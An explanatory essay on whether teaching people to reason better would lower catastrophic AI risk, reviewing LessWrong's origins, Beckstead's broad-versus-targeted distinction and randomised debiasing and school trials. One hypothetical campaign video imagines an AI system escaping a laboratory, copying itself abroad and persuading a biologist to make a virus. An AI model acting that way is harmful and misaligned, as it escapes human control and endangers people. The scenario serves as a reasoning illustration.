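# Would better public reasoning reduce the risk from AI, and how soon?

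## The argument that better public reasoning would lower AI risk

Most work on making advanced artificial intelligence safer deals with the AI systems themselves, or with the laws and companies around them. A smaller body of work focuses on improving how people in general form beliefs and make decisions, through classes in reasoning, training against known errors of judgement, public forecasting websites and, more recently, AI tools that help users check facts or weigh evidence. Its supporters expect a society that thinks more clearly to judge the dangers of AI more accurately and to act on them in time.

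AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, a takeover by AI systems or a permanent loss of human control. Smaller harms, such as unfair hiring software, count only if they make a catastrophe more likely. General reasoning is skill at forming accurate beliefs and making sound decisions on any subject. A virologist uses general reasoning, rather than knowledge of viruses, to choose a mortgage or decide how far to trust a newspaper story about AI.

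### Where the idea came from

Worry about AI and interest in human error grew up together, largely in the work of one writer. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and which worked on the dangers of machines cleverer than people. From November 2006 he and Robin Hanson, an economist, were the main authors of a group blog called Overcoming Bias. In early March 2009, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about how to think well. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

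Two of his posts from that month set out the plan. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published on 12 March, Yudkowsky treated religious belief as a symptom of a general weakness in how people handle evidence. The thought experiment he built on this view is useful even to readers who don't share it. A teacher gives a course on general methods, including what counts as evidence, the rules of probability, how pressure to conform biases opinion, and how to tell a real explanation from a phrase that only stops people asking questions. The teacher may not mention or hint at religion, even in examples. Five years later, somebody counts how many of the students have lost their religion, compared with a control group. Nobody had run this experiment when he wrote. Yudkowsky guessed that a quick introduction to nearly all of the material would fit into one undergraduate course with no prerequisites,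 and he took the fact that some Nobel laureates had never learned it as a sign of how low the general standard was.

Yudkowsky does not mention AI in that post, but he does in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which followed on 29 March. There he explained that the institute's work had stalled for years until he turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He argued that some causes take more clear thinking than usual to appreciate, whether as a supporter or a sympathetic bystander, and he considered his own an extreme case. He named atheism and marijuana legalisation as other examples, and suggested that such causes share the work of teaching people to reason. Each would teach a little general reasoning on the side, point its supporters to common material, and accept that many of the people it trained would help other causes instead.

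Much of the benefit of better public reasoning goes to other causes, which is a serious drawback for anyone who cares chiefly about AI. The plan also depends on people agreeing with its supporters once they reason more clearly, and supporters of nearly every cause believe that clearer reasoning would lead people to agree with them.

The same year, Yudkowsky gave a talk in New York called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he singled out the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more plausible when it has more details, although each added detail makes it less probable. The reporter thought the example ridiculous, arguing that "plausible" does not mean "probable". The fallacy still matters a good deal to arguments about AI, because they tend to be long, detailed stories.

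Later versions of the idea changed the audience or the method. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit from the same circle, began training small groups. Others now want to use AI to improve reasoning. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that people will have to think more clearly and coordinate better to get through the arrival of advanced AI, and that certain AI tools could help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, concerns a period in which AI speeds up technological progress enormously. It counts among the challenges of that period using AI to improve a society's "collective epistemology", the ways in which the society arrives at its beliefs, without letting AI distort them.

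### Broad and targeted interventions

Improving public reasoning is a broad intervention, meaning that it would help humanity handle many problems besides AI, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A targeted intervention, such as AI safety research or a particular AI law, addresses one identified problem.

The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which described a spectrum from broad to targeted efforts. The broad end includes efforts such as better education for talented young people, whose benefits pass from person to person in ways nobody can foresee. Beckstead called these ripple effects. The targeted end includes efforts such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere between. In a talk a few weeks later, *How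 to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with whatever challenges turn up.

Beckstead saw a good case for both. In favour of targeted work, he thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, and worth doing even for someone who knows very little about what that future will be like. The threats are real, and markets, governments and donors have little incentive to deal with them. One can also ask detailed questions about them, such as which risks are largest and which measures would reduce them most.

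The case for broad work starts from how badly people predict the future. Many events that permanently changed history had effects that nobody could have foreseen. Even when a moment was obviously important, as when a small group of men drafted the US Constitution, an outsider would have struggled to name in advance the specific measures worth pushing for. Beckstead concluded that the most promising ways to bring about lasting improvements may be highly indirect, and he listed education, science, the political system and "our collective wisdom as stewards of the future" among the things to improve. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reproduces his example of someone in the year 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and wants future people to have fast long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste that person's life, but becoming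 a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies might do some good.

In the thesis, Beckstead used a rough calculation about faster economic and technological progress to show how such a general improvement could reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that over the next 100 years there is a 1 per cent chance of a war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. Suppose also that faster progress gets humanity through this dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, cutting the chance of the initial war by one hundredth. The chance of extinction then falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million. If humanity can otherwise expect another 10 billion years, that reduction adds 100 expected years of civilisation.

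Beckstead made plain that his inputs were guesses. He also allowed that someone else might make the same calculation and find that faster progress loses 100 expected years. But he thought it unlikely that the good and bad effects would cancel out. A broad effort can therefore matter a great deal even when nobody is sure whether it helps or harms.

The EA Forum entry recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's reply to the historical examples. Ord argues that most of the risk of extinction today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so people can now name the danger in a way that a person in 1500 could not. He adds that broad interventions already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones, so even people who disagree about their relative merits should favour targeted ones.

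The reply about history is strong for AI, because the danger has already been named and has its own research field. That makes the telephone example much less persuasive. It is still partly relevant, because people can know that AI is the problem without knowing which measures will help. The point about money is harder to apply, because the huge sums go to schools, universities and science in general, and only a small fraction pays for anything designed to improve general reasoning. Beckstead himself wrote that nobody knew how broad or narrow the best efforts would turn out to be.

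The EA Forum entry also distinguishes the number of steps between an effort and its result from the number of paths that lead there. Handing out mosquito nets saves lives in a few steps and along one path. Promoting peace lowers the risk of extinction along countless paths, each long. Promoting better public reasoning seems similar, since it might improve medical choices, elections and household budgets, and only some of its paths involve AI. An effort to improve reasoning could therefore be worthwhile even if it did nothing to reduce AI risk.

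### The six premises

Better public reasoning can lower AI risk only through a series of steps that involve AI, all of which have to happen. The argument that they will has six premises.

1. General reasoning can be improved by deliberate effort.
2. The gains last and reach enough people.
3. Better reasoners form more accurate beliefs about AI.
4. Those beliefs change the decisions of governments and companies.
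5. The changed decisions lower the risk on balance.
6. All this happens before the decisive choices are made.

The argument could fail at any step. Perhaps no existing course makes people reason better, or students forget what they learned within months. A course might work well for the few who enrol but never reach anyone else. People might get much better at judging medical statistics without getting better at judging AI. Even if they judge AI correctly, legislatures and company boards might ignore them.

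Premise 5 is needed because accurate beliefs can have bad results. A government that correctly concludes that advanced AI will bring military power may decide to build it faster. Beckstead's worry about the direction of economic growth's effect therefore also applies to public opinion. The words "on balance" allow for some harmful decisions if the helpful ones outweigh them.

Premise 6 is about timing. The decisive choices are those that are very hard to reverse, such as whether to build a system that its makers cannot reliably control, or how much authority to give it. Forethought expects the world to face choices of this magnitude on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are used to. Better reasoning cannot affect choices that have already been made, so the value of a slow programme depends on AI timelines, estimates of when AI powerful enough to change civilisation will arrive.

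This argument is as open to the conjunction fallacy as any other. As an illustration, if each of the six premises has an 80 per cent probability, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all six hold is about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is under 2 per cent. This calculation is crude because most of the premises can hold to a degree, and a gain that half fades may still be worth having. Even so, six premises that each sound reasonable can lead to a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

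### Whose reasoning?

"Enough people" in premise 2 means very different numbers depending on who is supposed to reason better.

The public affects AI policy indirectly, through votes, opinion polls, purchases and complaints. It is also so large that, in a country with 250 million adults, a course that reaches 100,000 of them reaches only one in 2,500. Any way of improving the public's reasoning therefore has to cost little per person or spread on its own.

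Decision-makers are the legislators, officials, chief executives and board members who decide what governments and companies do. There are few of them, so a programme could reach a meaningful share with a modest budget. Their beliefs also influence decisions directly, but don't always determine them. A chief executive may reason faultlessly about the danger to the world and still do what is best for the company.

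People who work on AI, such as engineers, safety researchers and evaluators, make many of the choices that affect its risks in their daily work. They already know the subject, so the open question is whether training in general reasoning would help them further, for instance by making them quicker to notice that a favourite theory has failed.

These groups overlap, most obviously when a researcher runs an AI company. In his 2009 posts, Yudkowsky had two of them in mind, the supporters who might do the work and the bystanders who might at least not obstruct it. Evidence about one group does not carry over easily to another, so an experiment on undergraduates is weak evidence about cabinet ministers. A small audience does not make an effort targeted in Beckstead's sense. A workshop on probability for an AI company's staff is broad in what it teaches, however few people attend.

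### Teaching people to reason and telling them that AI is dangerous

A public campaign about the dangers of AI can skip premises 1 and 3, because its organizers give people a conclusion and hope they will act on it. People who are taught to reason decide for themselves, and they may reach a conclusion that the teacher dislikes.

Suppose a campaign video shows an AI system escaping from a laboratory in California in 2031, copying itself to rented computers in three countries, designing a virus and persuading a bankrupt biologist to make it. The campaigner will be pleased if viewers come away thinking this quite likely. A viewer who has learned about the conjunction fallacy will give the story a very low probability, because every one of those details has to come true. The same viewer should also notice that AI might cause a catastrophe in thousands of other ways, so the low probability of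 this story is little guide to the overall risk. Training in reasoning could therefore make people less frightened by the video but either more or less worried about AI. Researchers who asked only how likely the story seemed would conclude that the video had worked and that the training had failed.

Yudkowsky's imaginary course has a rule that deals with part of this difficulty. The teacher must not make the slightest move against religion, because nobody could then tell whether the students changed their minds through better reasoning or through persuasion. A reasoning course that took all its examples from AI disasters would have the same problem. But his design is a poor model for AI in one respect, because he fixed the right answer in advance and counted the course a success if more students arrived at it. Well-informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so a fair test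 has to measure whether the students' beliefs became more accurate, not how many students are worried.

### Four measures of a training programme

Researchers who test such programmes rely on a few standard measures, and the same imaginary course can illustrate them.

*Effect size* is the difference between the trained and the untrained group in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

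d = (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

If untrained students average 50 points on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 10, and trained students average 55, then d is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 69 per cent of the untrained ones. At a d of 0.2 the figure is 58 per cent, a difference that is hard to detect without a large sample. Some researchers report g, which is d corrected for small samples.

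*Retention* is the share of the gain that remains after a stated time. If d is 0.5 on the last day of the course and 0.2 a year later, retention after one year is 40 per cent. Yudkowsky's five-year wait would be a demanding test of retention.

*Transfer* is the use of a trained skill on problems unlike those in the training. Solving last week's exercise with new numbers requires hardly any transfer. Yudkowsky's students would need a great deal, because they would have to apply what they had learned to a subject their teacher never mentioned, and nobody would tell them that it applied. People who learn reasoning through examples about medicine or sport and then have to judge AI are in the same position.

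*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives things a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them come true. Researchers also check whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that do happen, because a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A single event can't show whether a forecast was good. If somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent and the century passes safely, the forecast may have been excellent or terrible. Researchers therefore have to measure calibration on large numbers of questions with known answers, and then assume that a person who does well on those will also do well on AI, which may not be true.

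## Whether reasoning can be taught, and how long the gains last

Yudkowsky's imaginary course had to change students' minds five years later, on a subject their teacher never mentioned. Psychologists have run dozens of easier tests of the first premise. Usually they teach students about a few known errors of judgement, which is called debiasing, and then quiz them. Trained students do better. Far fewer researchers have tested the same people again months later, or given them a problem without revealing that it was related to the training.

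### The average gain

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected every randomised trial of such teaching they could find, 54 in all, with 10,941 participants. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the training, so the trained and untrained groups should start out alike. The researchers could pool 160 results from 41 of these trials, and the average gain over the control groups was g = 0.26.

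A g of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. A randomly chosen trained student will outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 times in 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.39, which puts the average trained student ahead of between 56 and 65 per cent of untrained students. The interval is for the average effect across many courses, so a particular course may do much better or much worse.

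The true average is probably lower. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means distortion of the results by flaws in the trial. For example, a report may not explain how the researchers assigned people to groups, or many participants may have dropped out. The reviewers also saw some risk of publication bias, which arises because trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. These problems can push an estimate either way, but they more often inflate it.

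Even if the 0.26 figure is accurate, it applies only to the tasks the courses targeted. Swaryandini and colleagues left open how deeply students learn and whether they use what they learn outside the classroom.

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a lighter account by some of the reviewers, takes its title from a tweet in which Elon Musk recommended teaching everyone a list of 50 biases at a young age. The reviewers had screened 19,636 abstracts. Educational games worked better than lectures, and lessons on several biases at once worked better than lessons on one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, hardly improved, and students who understood it well could still fall for it.

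The review lists the representativeness heuristic as another error that resisted teaching. People who rely on it judge how likely something is by how well it fits a typical example, which is one source of the conjunction fallacy. Both errors matter for arguments about AI risk, where the stories tend to be detailed and many people made up their minds some time ago.

### An hour with a game

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) reduced both of these persistent biases with about an hour of training. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid for the work. A 2005 report to the US president had found that intelligence analysts disregarded evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because it did not fit what they already believed.

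In their first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 278 people recruited in Pittsburgh to play a detective game or watch a half-hour video. Both covered confirmation bias and two other errors: attributing people's behaviour to their character when their circumstances explain it, and thinking oneself less biased than others. Players of the game look for a missing neighbour and have to make guesses from little evidence. At the end of each level, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their guesses were and practise on new problems. The video offered explanations and examples but no practice.

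Everyone took a test before the training, immediately after it, and online eight weeks later. Across all three biases, the game's players improved by a d of 1.68 immediately after training and kept about two thirds of that gain (1.11) at eight weeks. The video's viewers improved by 0.69 and kept nearly all of it. The game's effect on confirmation bias alone fell from 1.09 to 0.58. Viewers were better than players at naming the biases but worse at avoiding them, which is consistent with the reviewers' low opinion of lectures.

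A second experiment tested 269 other people on representativeness and two further biases. The gains on representativeness were very large, 1.51 for the game and 1.80 for the video, and both were still above 1.0 at the last test, after 12 weeks. The game also taught the rule of probability that people break when they commit the conjunction fallacy.

These numbers aren't comparable to the 0.26, because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group. Their d values compare people with their own earlier scores, and people tend to do better on a test they have taken before, even when the questions are new. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which some participants watched a video unrelated to biases. Eight weeks later they too were less biased than they had been just after watching it, apparently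 from practice alone, although people who had played debiasing games improved more. Morewedge and colleagues' comparison between the game and the video is sounder, because they assigned people to one or the other at random.

An experiment that included an untrained group gave a much more modest result. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to three groups. One received no training, and another learned about ten biases in a three-hour session. The third spent three hours on what the researchers called analogical training. These students read several seemingly unrelated stories and worked out the mistake people made in all of them. They then recalled making the mistake themselves, learned a way to avoid it and predicted when they would need to use that method.

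Four weeks later, the analogical training had helped only with statistical errors, such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one. It had not reduced overconfidence, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, or the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). But the training covered ten biases in three hours, or 18 minutes each on average, so it may have failed because the students got too little teaching.

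### When nobody mentions the training

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies that checked whether debiasing lasts or transfers. They found 52 articles after removing duplicates, and 12 met their standards. To count as a test of retention, a study had to measure bias only 14 days or more after the training, and none of the 12 measured it after more than 12 weeks. Nearly all of them tested games or videos on the same handful of biases, which the intelligence agencies had picked, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Most found that the games still had an effect at the last test.

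Only one study met the reviewers' stricter standard for transfer. The standard required researchers to observe what people did in a realistic situation unlike the training, without telling them that anyone was checking for bias.

That study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), offered the detective game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. Before or after playing, the students worked through a case in one of their ordinary classes. A different teacher set the case, and nobody connected it with the game.

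The case puts the student in charge of a motor racing team that must decide whether to race on a cold day. Withdrawing would be expensive. A graph of past engine failures at various temperatures looks inconclusive, and a student who wants to race can stop there. But combining that graph with one of the races without failures shows that the engine is almost certain to fail. The case is a disguised version of the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

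Very little in the game resembled the racing case. In one exercise, a cake turns out well although the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. Players learn to leave out the honey, keep everything else the same and see whether the cake is still good, rather than run the tempting test of baking another cake with honey. To do well on the racing case, they had to recognise without a hint that they should again look for evidence against the answer they favoured.

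Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, which was the wrong decision. Most of the 182 who had played it also chose to race (58.8 per cent). If the game caused the difference, it led about 13 students in every 100 to a better decision. Korteling and colleagues write that the training transferred for about 19 per cent of the students, but that figure is the relative drop in the share who chose to race.

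The students had picked their own training dates rather than being assigned them at random, so sharper students may have signed up for earlier ones. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of the habit of checking one's first answer. To see whether this explained the result, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 94 students who had played within three days of the case, before or after. Those two groups should have been more alike, so the gap should have shrunk if students who signed up early were simply better. Instead it widened, to 48.0 per cent against 72.7, which is fairly good evidence that the game made the difference. However, the researchers stressed in an article for PsyPost that they had run only one such experiment.

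Among the students who had played at least six weeks before the case, 63 per cent chose to race, compared with 57 per cent of those who had played 11 days before. The longer-delay group had only 57 people, so chance could easily have produced this difference or hidden a larger one.

Korteling and colleagues suspected that the students had learned only to look for disconfirming evidence when given a hypothesis to test, and that their wider tendency to favour their own beliefs was unchanged. This would also help explain why the game seemed to reduce confirmation bias when the reviewers of the 54 trials found it so hard to reduce. The skill is still useful, but nobody in the racing case had spent years defending the view that the engine was safe. People with settled views on AI are more likely to have defended them for a long time.

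The same authors have a deeper reason for pessimism: they think many biases come from the way brains work. In their view, a network of neurons that works by association will inevitably let irrelevant information affect a judgement, and no course can change that. They may be right, but a person who can't get rid of a bias may still learn a rule for working around it, just as people who can't multiply large numbers in their heads learn to do it on paper.

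Aczel and colleagues recount an older experiment with a more troubling result. Researchers taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from one of two subjects, and then tested them on both. On the day of the training, it made no difference which subject the examples came from. Two weeks later, people did better on the subject they had studied, so their ability to apply the principle to the other subject had faded faster. A test of transfer on the last day of a course can therefore greatly overstate how much transfer will last.

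### A semester of critical thinking

The largest lasting gains come from a much longer course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a one-semester class in the philosophy department of an American state university. It covered a range of topics, but the researchers were interested in five rules:

- A correlation alone does not show that one thing caused another.
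- Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so a change back towards the average needs no special explanation.
- Money, time and effort that nobody can recover are no reason to carry on.
- A choice is good or bad only by comparison with the alternatives.
- Independent events don't make up for past runs of luck. (Believing that a fair coin is due for tails after many heads is the gambler's fallacy.)

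Instructors introduced each rule with a case so easy that most students applied the rule without knowing it. In one case, someone eats a chocolate bar, has acne the next day and concludes that chocolate causes acne. Most students could see what was wrong, and they soon persuaded the rest. In the case for the rule about alternatives, a person who may choose one of three envelopes finds five dollars in the first and takes it without looking in the others. The instructor had the students state and defend the rule themselves, then asked them to commit to it. In years of teaching, the instructors had never seen a student refuse in front of the class. The students also learned a jingle for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

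Students spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise when a rule applies. They worked on harder cases, with the five rules mixed together so that they could not tell in advance which one they would need. They might have to decide whether capital punishment deters crime and then whether an exercise programme works. Without training, a student may answer the first question from political conviction and the second from personal experience, and never notice that both call for the same rule. When students made a mistake, the teacher reminded them of an easy case and asked whether this wasn't the same problem. They then had to either give up a rule they had publicly endorsed or admit the mistake. They usually admitted it, often with some embarrassment.

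Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. Each test question gave some facts and a conclusion, and students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the facts supported the conclusion. In one question, crime in Moldova falls by 3 per cent in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion is that the law worked. The facts in these questions gave little or no support, so low ratings were correct.

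At the start the two groups did equally badly. By the end of the semester the trained students' average rating on the sunk cost question had dropped from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other students' had stayed at about 5.5. The effect size (d) for that rule was 2.01, and for causes, regression and alternatives it ranged from 0.91 to 1.42. Only the gambler's fallacy showed no significant gain. Both groups already gave ratings close to 2 on that question before the course, so they had little room to improve, and the result can't show whether the teaching of that rule failed.

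Sixteen months later the researchers sent everyone new questions, and 94 students answered, of whom 28 had taken the class. Bishop and colleagues report d values between 0.83 and 1.06 for the four rules. Those figures summarise how differently the two groups changed over all three tests, including the one on which the trained students had just finished the course. A direct calculation from the published averages gives the gap at each date for the same 94 people:

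| Rule | Gap at end of class (d) | Average rating at 16 months, trained | Average rating at 16 months, untrained | Gap at 16 months (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 1.3 | 3.39 | 4.98 | 1.0 |
| Regression | 1.9 | 3.18 | 4.25 | 0.6 |
| Sunk costs | 2.4 | 1.86 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| Alternatives | 1.6 | 2.32 | 4.95 | 1.5 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.2 | 1.86 | 2.52 | 0.4 |

The students kept almost everything they had learned about comparing alternatives but only about a third of what they had learned about regression. These shares are rough, because the later test used different questions, which may have been easier or harder. On sunk costs, for instance, even the untrained students' ratings fell by more than a point between the end of the semester and the last test. Still, most of the gaps between trained and untrained students had lasted more than a year and were several times the average in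 the trials that Swaryandini and colleagues pooled.

The students chose their own classes, and those who signed up for critical thinking may have been keener to improve. The first test suggests they weren't better at it beforehand, and it is hard to believe they would have reached a d of 2 by the end of the semester without the teaching. But keen students may get more from the same teaching. The study is therefore good evidence that the class worked for those who took it, but much weaker evidence that it would work as well for students who were required to take it. The same doubt applies to rationality workshops, whose participants also choose to attend.

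The result could also overstate the gains if the students who had learned most were the ones who returned, since only about a quarter of each group answered the last test. But at the end of the semester, the 28 trained students who later returned had scored much like the whole trained group, somewhat better on causes and slightly worse on sunk costs and alternatives. With 28 people and one question for each rule, the exact sizes of the gaps are very uncertain. An earlier comparison by the same team, with 147 trained students and 248 others, found the same pattern 19 weeks after the class, which makes a fluke less likely.

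The choice of rules is a bigger problem than either of these. Bishop and colleagues picked them partly because they are simple, specific and easy to test. Each forbids a certain kind of inference, so a student who spots the forbidden pattern knows the answer. One group had practised these rules for months, and the other philosophy classes hadn't been taught them. The large gap between the groups reflects impressive teaching, but it doesn't measure general reasoning. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to weigh evidence that points in different directions, which simple rules like these don't cover.

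The test also strongly reminded students of the course. All the questions had the same layout as before, and the invitation came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the class. In the racing case in Paris, by contrast, nothing reminded people of their training. The students did have to apply their rules to new subjects such as water pollution and war, so some transfer took place, but they may well have guessed what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

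Students can also do well on such a test by doubting everything. Bishop and colleagues checked for this with two questions in which the facts did support the conclusion. In one, crime had fallen by 3 per cent in Moldova, which had a new law, but by only 1 per cent in similar countries without it. At the end of the class, trained students rated these good arguments nearly as highly as the others did. At 16 months they were a little more doubtful, and on one of the questions the groups differed significantly in how their ratings had changed. The effect is small beside the gains, but it deserves watching because a course that taught people to doubt every argument would lead them to dismiss sound warnings about AI along with foolish ones.

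Aczel and colleagues' students got a few minutes on sunk costs and were no better four weeks later, whereas Bishop's students came back to the same rule all semester and were much better 16 months later. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but long practice with feedback is the most likely explanation. Such practice also makes the class expensive, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to extend this teaching to whole school systems.

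### People who judge risks for a living

Most of this evidence comes from students and other young adults. The people who advise governments are older and more experienced, and they might have less to learn or be less willing to learn it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested training on such advisers in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They ran the study at a conference in autumn 2022 attended by more than half of the national risk analysts of a European country, which the researchers agreed not to name. These analysts estimate the probability and impact of dangers such as floods, wars and pandemics, and their government uses the estimates to set policy.

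The analysts filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the racing case together and then filled in another questionnaire. Master's students in risk-related subjects did the same. The training took about 40 minutes, and 56 analysts and 116 students gave usable answers. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones.

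The analysts had less of it to begin with, even on unrelated subjects, though the researchers had expected them to do better only in their own field. This mildly supports the idea that general reasoning skill exists and that people can learn it, although people who already reasoned well may have been more likely to become analysts.

The fall in biased answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was no untrained group and everyone took the second questionnaire on the same day as the lecture, while it was fresh in their minds. Half the participants got one version first and half got the other, so an easier second questionnaire can't explain the improvement, but practice could explain part of it. After the training, the average analyst still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions.

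Both groups also went on believing that they were less biased than the average person. People's ratings of their own bias were unrelated to how biased their answers were, so self-assessment is a poor way to decide who needs training. The study does suggest that experienced people can still be taught. Heerma van Voss and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' next national risk assessment was any more accurate.

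### Real decisions and later years

Almost nobody has measured whether debiasing changes what people do when the result matters to them. Among the studies of transfer, the racing case comes closest, but it was a classroom exercise about an imaginary car. Aczel and colleagues asked their trained students whether they could remember deciding anything differently because of the training. For the statistical biases, 58 per cent of those with analogical training said yes, against 32 per cent of the other trained group, who had learned about the biases and some ways to counter them. The difference is interesting because the students were assigned to their groups at random, but people's memories of why they decided something are not very reliable.

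Some work with professionals uses more realistic material. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a workshop for people who design software reduced confirmation bias, excessive optimism and the habit of clinging to the first idea or number that comes up. The students in the experiment discussed their own university projects, and the practitioners discussed real systems. Researchers would have to follow the projects for months to find out whether such a workshop leads to better software. Forecasting is a partial exception, because later events show whether a forecaster was right.

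Korteling and colleagues may have missed relevant evidence, because they searched for the terms "debiasing" and "bias mitigation" and left out studies of better decision-making in general. Their review would not have included, for example, a trial of financial education that followed people's actual debts.

There is almost as little evidence about later years. Korteling and colleagues called for studies lasting at least a year. Bishop's study meets that standard at 16 months, but only for four rules and 28 trained students. University degrees give a hint about the effects of longer teaching. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, social science students reason better about statistics in their last year than in their first, and they improve more than students of the humanities or natural sciences. But the researchers tested them while they were still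 at university, so the result doesn't show whether the gains last after graduation.

Small effects take large samples to detect, which helps explain why such studies are rare. A trial needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.26. If 40 per cent of that gain survives after some years, d falls to about 0.1, and the trial needs nearly 1,600 people in each group at the final test. If only a quarter of the participants answer, as happened to Bishop and colleagues, the researchers have to enrol about 13,000 people at the start, more than took part in all 54 trials that Swaryandini and colleagues found combined.

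## Reaching a whole population

Large trials have been run in ordinary schools. One in the Indian state of Bihar enrolled 13,592 students, and a series in East Africa enrolled more than 20,000. The pupils learned to judge claims about health, which is a narrower skill than general reasoning, and nobody tested them on AI. But these trials come closest to showing what happens when such teaching is used outside psychology departments.

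### Lessons in ordinary schools

Informed Health Choices is a set of lessons about claims that a treatment works. Children learn, for example, that one person's recovery proves little and that a fair comparison needs two similar groups of people. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, tested a version for ten- to twelve-year-olds in 120 schools in central Uganda. Half of the schools, chosen at random, taught nine double lessons in one term, using a comic book and exercise books, after their teachers had attended a two-day workshop.

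At the end of the term, 69.0 per cent of the children in these schools passed a multiple-choice test on the material, compared with 26.8 per cent in the other schools. A year later the figures were 80.1 and 51.5 per cent. The trained children had remembered what they had learned, but the untrained ones had partly caught up, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The remaining gap in average scores was 16.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

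The weak point is that many children missed the later test, which only 62 per cent of the trained group and 45 per cent of the untrained group took. On the most pessimistic assumption about who was missing, the gap between the groups shrinks to 6.4 points. Nsangi and colleagues thought this assumption unlikely, because the absent children from the untrained schools would have to have been as good as the best of the trained ones.

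A later version for secondary schools was shorter and cheaper, with ten 40-minute lessons that teachers ran from a phone or computer, and no textbooks. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials of this version in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, covering 244 schools and 11,344 students. Just after the course, 58.1 per cent of trained students passed the test, compared with 25.7 per cent of untrained students. A year later the figures were 52.6 and 28.7 per cent. The course seems to have worked best where students started at the lowest level. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5 per cent of trained students in Rwanda passed after a year, compared with 19.5 per cent of untrained students.

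Chesire and colleagues put retention at 88 per cent, but they compared the trained students only with their own earlier results. The statistically adjusted gap between trained and untrained schools fell from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points, so about 77 per cent of the gain remained, which is still a good result for about seven hours of teaching.

The same team designed the lessons and the test, and the test covered exactly the ideas in the lessons. To find out whether students used those ideas, the researchers asked ten students in each school to recall a health claim they had met in the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. In the trained schools 23 per cent got all of this right, compared with 12 per cent in the other schools. The training may have nearly doubled the share who could do this, but most trained students still could not. When students explained whether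 they would follow the advice, more than 80 per cent in both groups cited personal experience. About half of the teachers noticed students relying on claims that the lessons had used as examples of what not to believe.

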